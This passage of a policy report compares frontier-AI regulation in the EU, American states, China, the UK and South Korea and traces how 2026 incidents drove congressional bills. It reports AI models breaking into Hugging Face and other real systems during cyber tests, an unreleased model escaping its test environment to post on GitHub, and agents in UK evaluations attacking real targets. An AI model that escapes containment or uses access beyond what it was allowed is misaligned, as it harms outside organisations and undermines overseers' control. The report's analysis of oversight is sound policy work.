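A state that waited could therefore leave its residents without any binding frontier rules for years. State laws may also lead to a national rule sooner, because companies facing several of them have more reason to ask Congress for one. CSIS argues that Congress should treat the state laws as experiments to learn from, not as obstacles.

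Some opponents of the administration's plan would accept preemption under certain conditions. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and she wants the standard to include independent testing. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and the leading bill's Democratic sponsor now wants any federal standard to be a minimum that states may exceed. Companies would then have a national rule but still face differing state laws.

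## The case that the European Union leads

The case that the European Union leads rests mostly on the AI Act, a single binding law on frontier models that applies in 27 countries. Congress is still arguing about such a law. The Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws, and it lets one regulator order a model off the market. The case is weaker on enforcement, because the regulator got its main powers only in August 2026 and by early December had used them only to ask companies questions.

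### Two tiers of models

The AI Act covers frontier models as part of a larger class, general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It applies to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, including companies from outside the EU, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The lower tier starts at about 10²³ FLOP of training computation, a figure from the Commission's guidelines. That is not much. A model with 8 billion parameters gets there with about 2.1 trillion training tokens:

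6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP

CSIS reports that developers in this tier must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. They must also publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many have supplied only sketchy information or none. These duties mostly help copyright holders and businesses that build on the models, and would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

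The safety rules apply to the upper tier of models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A model enters this tier when its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also add a smaller model to the tier. Trinity Large, trained with roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have only the basic duties unless the AI Office added it.

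Designation deals with Governor Newsom's worry that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one. California considered something similar and dropped it. CSIS explains that under an earlier version of S.B. 53, the attorney general would have reported such a danger to the legislature, which would have had to pass another law before the state could treat the smaller company as a large developer.

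Developers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to a Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This delay covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in 2024 and is well above the upper threshold.

### The four duties for systemic-risk models

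A company must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of these models, according to the European Commission's help desk for the Act. It then has four duties on top of the basic ones:

1. It must evaluate the model, using its own staff or outsiders.
2. It must assess the systemic risks and mitigate them.
3. It must report serious incidents.
4. It must keep the model secure against theft and attack.

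Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can find serious flaws in banking software. The company has to work out who might misuse that ability and how much damage they could do. It then has to reduce the risk, perhaps by screening requests or limiting who gets access, and protect the model's weights, because a thief with a copy could remove the screening. If someone still uses the model in a serious attack, the company has to report it.

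The Act gives almost no detail on how to do any of this. Member states' governments had been reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers, according to CSIS, and generative AI was still new. Legislators therefore settled on broad duties and left the specifics to a code of practice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after a drafting process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the University of Turku. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for developers of systemic-risk models.

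Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it gets a lighter administrative burden and more certainty that it is complying with the Act. As the lawyer Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. The Commission's fines are for breaking the Act, so breaking the Code matters legally only as evidence that a company has broken the Act.

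The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission now says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sets tiers of acceptable and unacceptable risk, assesses each model against them and applies safeguards. The developer publishes the framework, redacted or summarised if necessary. These steps closely resemble those in the state laws. The Code has little on whistleblowers, but CSIS notes that a separate EU directive already protects them quite strictly.

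The Code goes further than California and New York on outside evaluation. A signatory must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe, or the company can't find adequate experts. Both exceptions could cover many models, because developers often release a model that is only a modest improvement on the last one, and few people outside the companies know how to test for, say, a model's ability to evade its developer's control. The second exception also depends on who counts as an adequate expert, the subject of an AI Office workshop described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Illinois requires a yearly audit without these exceptions, but its auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the Code's evaluators examine the model.

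The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm:

- two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure
- five days if it is a serious breach of cybersecurity
- ten days if someone dies
- fifteen days if it damages health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The European Union's two-day deadline is shorter than the usual deadline in any of the three states. For a cybersecurity breach, New York and Illinois have a shorter deadline than the EU, 72 hours, if the breach meets their definition of a critical safety incident. The states also have a shorter deadline, 24 hours, when lives are in danger.

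How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline, as the Hugging Face hack showed. California said the hack did not meet its reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. Under the EU's rules, a cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt. This is a strong argument for the European approach if these laws are mainly meant to keep governments informed about what is going wrong.

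### More models, risks and harms

CSIS finds the EU's coverage broader than any state law's on all three counts. The rules compare as follows:

| | EU rules for systemic-risk models | California, New York and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Models above the compute threshold (Epoch AI, May 2026) | About 18 | 3 |
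| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control |
| Harm that counts | Can be a single death, a serious breach or damage to the environment | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for a catastrophic risk |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
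| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No |

The finding holds up well for the laws that states have passed. The cyberattack that injures 40 people and causes $900 million of damage is too small to be a catastrophe under any of the three states' laws, but it would easily count as a serious incident in the EU.

CSIS is more cautious elsewhere in the same paper, saying only that the EU covers more than "most U.S. state bills", perhaps partly because of a Michigan bill. That bill uses spending instead of computation to decide which models to cover, and CSIS thinks its drafters may have had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. A model that cheap could fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case the EU's safety duties would apply only if the AI Office designated it. But Michigan hasn't passed the bill.

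The value of the extra breadth depends on what one wants from the law. Large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights are real harms, but covering them does little for someone concerned mainly with engineered pandemics or loss of control, and it could take up a small regulator's time. The lower compute threshold matters more because it covers about fifteen models that the states' main duties miss. Several of those could be nearly as capable as models above 10²⁶, since developers now get more capability from the same computation.

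### What the digital omnibus delayed

News that Europe had delayed its AI Act gave some readers the impression that it was retreating on frontier AI. The law in question is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member states' governments, the omnibus changed these dates:

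- The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- The duties for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.
- National authorities have until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out new AI systems.
- Providers have a grace period until 2 December 2026 to add technical markings to AI-generated content.

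The omnibus moved the high-risk dates partly because the European standards bodies were unlikely to finish the technical standards before late 2026, according to the University of Turku. It also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

None of these delays affects the duties on general-purpose models, which the law firm DLA Piper confirms remain in place. Those duties had applied for almost a year when the omnibus took effect, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule six days later. The label "high-risk" is confusing here because it refers to how people use an AI system, not to how powerful the underlying model is.

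Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus even expanded the AI Office's responsibilities. When a company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the AI Office supervises the system too. National authorities remain responsible for supervision in some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can start by demanding information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies risk a fine if they ignore a demand or give misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, with help from independent experts. An alert from its scientific panel, a group of outside specialists, can also trigger an evaluation. The developer must then give access to the model, possibly including its source code.

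The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are the powers that the American states left out. The two limits on its fines, 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

Because the higher limit applies, a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover, so the rule could be harsher on small developers than on large ones. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum.

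American officials had similar practical power in June, when they got Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to limit a third. The EU, however, has published procedures for using its power. Rules in force since 10 August cover how the Commission opens and closes a case and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer in a dispute with officials would much prefer this process to a phone call from the White House. But the process is also slower, and the Commission has not yet shown whether it could restrict a dangerous model within days.

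### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked these companies about copyright compliance, but sent security questions only to some developers of the most advanced models.

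Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, would not name those developers. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second demand and then fine it.

In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

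Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the EU as investigating in October, but by 6 December the Commission had no formal case open and had fined nobody.

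The EU was behind the United States on enforcement. California had sued OpenAI in November, and the federal government had forced two Anthropic models offline before the Commission had any power to act. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, so this may change quickly.

The Commission also prefers persuasion. It calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its "first tool of choice" and planned, if anything, to intensify them after August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. These private talks may have made companies safer, but outsiders have little evidence to judge whether they did.

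### Accidents that happen during testing

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could fail on a point of law. The AI Act exempts research, and the models broke into outside systems while the companies were testing them. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Google has since disclosed that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), so the question now concerns at least three of the leading developers.

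People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That is plausible, because a developer has to notify the Commission while it is still developing a systemic-risk model, which suggests that the legislators meant the safety duties to start before release. It would also be odd for the research exemption to cover work that had damaged someone else's computers. Still, a court could read the exemption more broadly.

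California's S.B. 53 is clearer on this point because it expressly covers risks from models that large developers use only internally, but it defines incidents too narrowly. The EU's definition is wide enough, but its law may not apply to the place where the accident began. To cover these cases properly, legislators would need to combine California's scope with the EU's definition.

### Broad duties and unverified claims

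Critics also point out that the Act's four duties are vague and that the details are in a voluntary code. A developer could argue for years about what "mitigate" requires. The state laws leave less room for that argument, since a court can compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework.

But the vagueness also helps the regulator. Under the state laws, a developer with a weak framework complies as long as it follows that framework. Under the AI Act, the Commission can find the framework too weak, because the Act requires the developer to mitigate the risk. The Code gives developers and the Commission a shared idea of what is enough, and officials can revise it without amending the Act. The EU's law could therefore be much stricter than the American ones, but how strict it is in practice will depend on the Commission's first few decisions, which it hasn't made yet.

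A harder problem is that officials get most of their information from the companies themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell note that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training computation and test results. This is a fair criticism of nearly every law on frontier AI, but it matters more for the EU because the duties it imposes depend on judging how dangerous a model is.

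The AI Office is short of people to do the checking. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With about 18 models above 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch AI's count, that is two people per model:

36 ÷ 18 = 2

The real number of models was probably higher, and each developer has far more staff working on its own models. The office has tried to make up for this with outside help. It can use the experts on its scientific panel, and it has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and businesses that build on the models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser who specialises in the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

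### European law for American companies

Most of the major AI companies are American. Mistral was the only one of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index based in an EU country. Sceptics say it is easy for the EU to lead in regulating AI because it has little AI industry of its own.

The objection depends partly on what leading means. The EU does badly if leading means having the safest developers, since Mistral came last in the index. But if it means having the broadest binding rules, the companies' nationality doesn't matter, just as a country can have strict car safety standards without making cars.

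A developer's nationality limits what the rules can achieve. The Commission can take a model off the EU market, but it can't stop a company from training one in California or selling it in Ohio. A developer that dislikes the rules can keep its best model out of the EU and lose only its customers there. The fines are harder to avoid while a company still sells in the EU, because the Commission calculates the maximum from its worldwide turnover.

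Enforcement also means a dispute with the Trump administration, which already objects to Europe's safety rules. The Commission has its own reasons to hesitate, because withdrawing a leading American model would cut off the European businesses that rely on it, and few European models could replace it.

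## The cases for China, the United Kingdom and South Korea

China, the United Kingdom and South Korea can each reasonably claim to lead in at least one sense, but each claim has a major weakness. China requires chatbots and other generative AI services that could influence the public to pass a government check before release, while no American or European law requires one for frontier models. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, but companies voluntarily give its testers access that ordinary users don't get. South Korea has a national statute on very large models, while the US Congress has not yet passed one.

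### China's check before release

China regulates AI through a series of binding measures instead of one statute. Seven national authorities jointly issued the most important one for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The EU enacted its AI Act ten months later. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) credits China with the world's first binding rules on generative AI. China therefore has a strong claim to lead if leading means acting first.

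The measures apply to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess its security and register it before launch. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes one track for algorithms, which emphasises their effects on behaviour and society, and another for large models, which emphasises technical capabilities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the system.

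Companies in China have to meet the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). An earlier technical document, from 2024, gives an idea of what the assessment involves. Under that document, companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% of which had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

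China's best claim to lead is its standing rule, in place since 2023, that a company can't lawfully open its service to the public without registration. American officials got similar control over Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 only by using export law and an informal request.

### Political content and catastrophic harm

The strongest objection is that the check mostly concerns something other than catastrophic risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that a system's risk class in China depends mainly on its power to shape political discourse. The Interim Measures require content to be consistent with "core socialist values". A model could fully meet that requirement and still be very good at hacking into power stations.

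The measures also don't cover internal research and use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that can find serious flaws in banking software and lets only its own engineers use it. The company doesn't have to register that model, but it may well have to register a much weaker chatbot that discusses the news with the public. California's law does cover large developers' internal use. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

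The two kinds of control overlap. A company that has built filters to block political speech can use the same tools to block questions about nerve agents, and the authorities could add harder tests of dangerous capabilities to the standard without creating a new system. But a model's answers to a few thousand questions are weak evidence of what it could do as an agent with hours to work and internet access.

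China's labelling rules are also mainly about content. Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have needed both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also names labelling as a reason why enforcement intensified. China can therefore point to penalties under its AI rules, which the European Commission could not do by early December. However, these penalties are for labelling violations, and labels do not stop anyone from making a pathogen or launching a cyberattack.

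### Guidance on severe risks

Chinese officials have considered severe AI risks. A national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency team first published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It discusses AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the framework is non-binding. A second version followed in September 2025. Mills reports a third in September 2026, which extends to AI agents and open-source models, and writes that it "mandates" controls. That word is probably too strong, given that the earlier versions were non-binding.

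China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding and mentions AI for the first time. *Who Governs the Machine?* presents it as requiring risk monitoring and safety assessments. The wording quoted in *Boiling the Frog* is weaker, because it directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment" and doesn't itself require anything of developers. The government could build proper rules for frontier models on this law. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a draft standard, released by the government in July 2026, for grading the security risks of AI applications. Grading applications is useful, but the frontier laws in the EU and the American states start from the model rather than from how people use it.

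China therefore has binding rules on content but mostly voluntary guidance on catastrophic risks. This may help explain why its leading developers did so badly on safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index, even though they work under some of the world's strictest AI rules.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The comment period closed on 15 November. Exporters must register certain transfers until final rules take effect, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

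The draft reaches frontier models directly. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, written for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, it restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training computation
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capabilities among the ten best in the world

The first condition uses the same threshold that California uses to decide which companies must explain their safety measures, but China would use it to decide which technology needs permission to be exported. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 are all above the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it but ranks in the top ten.

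Some of the draft is clearly about safety. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry told reporters that it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. But most of the draft makes more sense as economic and military policy. It does not address whether a Chinese company may build a system that writes malicious software and use it at home.

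The exemptions support the same conclusion. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so a hacker abroad could keep using a dangerous Chinese model online. The controls would also not apply to technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. That exemption is realistic for published models, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but it means the important decision is whether to publish a model in the first place. The government seems to want a say in that decision. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. It's unclear whether that process included checks for dangerous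 capabilities.

### China's bid to lead abroad

China also wants other countries to follow its approach. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and the government published an action plan for global AI governance. The proposal appeals mainly to developing countries, which had little part in writing the European or American rules. It is weak evidence that China leads in safety, because the organisation as proposed would coordinate governments without imposing duties on developers.

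China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. If a model escaped from a laboratory in either country, a working channel could matter more than either country's registration rules, though this one is too new to have much of a record.

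### How the British testers got access

The United Kingdom gained access to frontier models by asking companies for it. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, more companies accepted the idea of government testing, and Sunak launched what is now UK AISI. The institute says it had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Three months later, it had more than 30 technical researchers and planned to open an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests.

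Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from specialists who work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that knows a good deal about how real attackers behave. A company that cooperates can also tell customers and legislators that it did. None of these reasons is a legal duty, and any of them could weaken if the institute published something that badly hurt a company's sales.

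Money made the British offer more attractive. In 2025 UK AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American centre was much smaller, and Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. At $1.30 to the pound, the British budget was more than eight times as large:

66 × 1.30 ÷ 10 ≈ 8.6

Those figures come from different years and may have changed since, but the gap is too big for that to matter much. Even the EU's model evaluation unit, which has legal powers, had far fewer staff when enforcement began.

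### Why the British results carry weight

UK AISI doesn't sell models, and it tests those of competing companies. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also publishes much of what it finds, which has become more valuable since the American centre stopped publishing its research.

For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

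Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, the simulation had no security team, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The finding therefore doesn't show that anyone with a subscription can now break into a well-run company. But the test is useful because it shows what the model can do without safeguards, which can fail and which thieves could remove if they stole the model's weights. A researcher using the public version can't easily find this out.

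The result also had an immediate use. The NCSC published its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and said organisations must reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). But both models were already on sale by then, and although the institute could warn potential victims, it could not compel OpenAI to act.

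### The missing British law

The main objection to the British case is that the United Kingdom is behind California if leading means imposing binding rules on developers. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill to do this. UK AISI was still working through voluntary partnerships in 2026, including a new one with Microsoft in May.

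I think the argument for the delay was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The argument is that a company may show its problems more freely to a scientist than to an official who could fine it, and that a law might turn the institute into an inspectorate that companies deal with through lawyers.

 The models are far more dangerous today, and a developer that dislikes a result can still decline the next test.

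UK AISI has had a serious safety failure of its own. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. The testers had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real systems. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI deserves credit for disclosing the incident promptly, but the incident shows that testing can be hazardous and that a skilled government body can make the same kind of mistake as the companies it checks.

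### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The country's best claim to lead is that it had a national AI law in force, including duties for the largest models, while the EU was still phasing in its own law and the US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

South Korea's safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative.

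The main weakness of South Korea's law is its low maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about a minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none were likely before 2027. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is the same.

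The threshold also limits what the law can do. The three models that Epoch AI counted above it all came from American companies, so for now the strictest part of the law applies mainly to them. These companies have good commercial reasons to stay on reasonable terms with the South Korean government, and a local representative may make them answer its questions, but the fine alone is unlikely to change how they build a model.

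### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom and South Korea have probably had more influence through diplomacy than through law. They hosted the first two of four international AI summits:

| Summit | Date | Main result for frontier safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on frontier risks |
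| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | 16 companies promised safety frameworks, and ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between testing bodies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Little new, and the United States and United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Little new, with more attention to spreading AI's benefits |

The word "safety" disappeared from the summits' title after the first meeting, and safety gradually stopped being the main topic. None of the summits produced a binding rule. Their most useful result for safety may be the Seoul commitments, which encouraged companies to write the frameworks that American states later required.

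The other lasting product is a network of government testing bodies. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and was its first chair. The founding members also included the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya, but not China. The members compare methods and run joint exercises, such as one in July 2025 on testing AI agents. Comparing methods matters because two governments that measure the same model differently may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

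In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The new name suits an American administration that had already removed "safety" from the name of its own centre. The network continued its work under the new name, including a meeting in Seoul that AISI wrote about in July 2026.

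American cooperation with the British is closer than the network requires. The two countries' institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that year they jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The partnership continued after the change of president, and in July 2026 the institutes published a joint study of a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capabilities.

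It is hard to rank the United Kingdom and the United States as testers of AI models, because the UK has the larger budget and publishes more, while the US has legal power over most of the companies whose models both want to test. If the White House used its unpublished framework to stop those companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments, UK AISI would lose access that much of its lead depends on.

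## How far incidents drove Congress's proposals

Between June and November 2026, House members published four proposals for regulating frontier AI, and Senate leaders negotiated a fifth. Congress had achieved little on the subject since 2023. One explanation is that legislators had heard warnings for years but acted only when they saw what the models could do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the model's cyber capabilities had motivated her to support a federal bill. Three months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

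Incidents largely explain when Congress's proposals appeared and why legislators now discuss them with urgency. They explain less of the proposals' contents, which mostly come from state laws and drafts that existed before the July incident.

### What the developers disclosed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outsider had broken into its systems. The intruder was an AI agent, and the company suspected that it came from a leading AI developer, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their cyber abilities. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and another was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

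Hugging Face was the main victim, but the models also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found that models in other tests had got into a few more accounts, though none of those cases was as serious. The day before, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

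The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three cases of unauthorised access to real computer systems. In September it added a fourth, which dated from January but which the company had found only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An incident-reporting law would not have brought that case to light before August, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The law would also have to require monitoring to catch such cases sooner.

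The White House reacted mildly at first. An official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress wanted a stronger response. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, partly because the company seemed to have missed the activity as it happened. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules.

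Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. CyberScoop reports that he accused the company of leaving important details out of its August technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had investigated the incident from outside, but Axios describes their work as incomplete and limited in scope. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, separately asked OpenAI about restrictions on the independent investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

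### The proposals side by side

None of the five proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Developers with the main duties | Who would enforce it | State frontier laws | Latest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act (4 June) | Revenue over $500 million | CAISI, with federal and state attorneys general | Overridden for three years | Discussion draft, partly succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
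| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (23 July) | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Overridden | In committee, with Trahan seeking changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (23 July) | At least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation cost over $100 million | Department of Homeland Security | No override reported | Introduced |
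| Senate talks (September) | Makers of the most advanced models | Still in dispute | Overridden | No published text in September |
| SAFE AI Act (19 November) | Frontier developers | Federal government | States could go further | Outline, with the text to follow |

### The Great American AI Act

Trahan wrote the June draft with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The 269-page draft also covers education, jobs and research, but its part on frontier models would largely turn California's law, S.B. 53, into federal law. Bullock notes that some of the transparency provisions copy S.B. 53 almost word for word. Large developers would have to follow a published safety framework and meet California's deadlines for reporting incidents.

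The draft adds licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they would check both whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois has no equivalent of the second check. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. CAISI would get up to $100 million a year, ten times its maximum for 2026.

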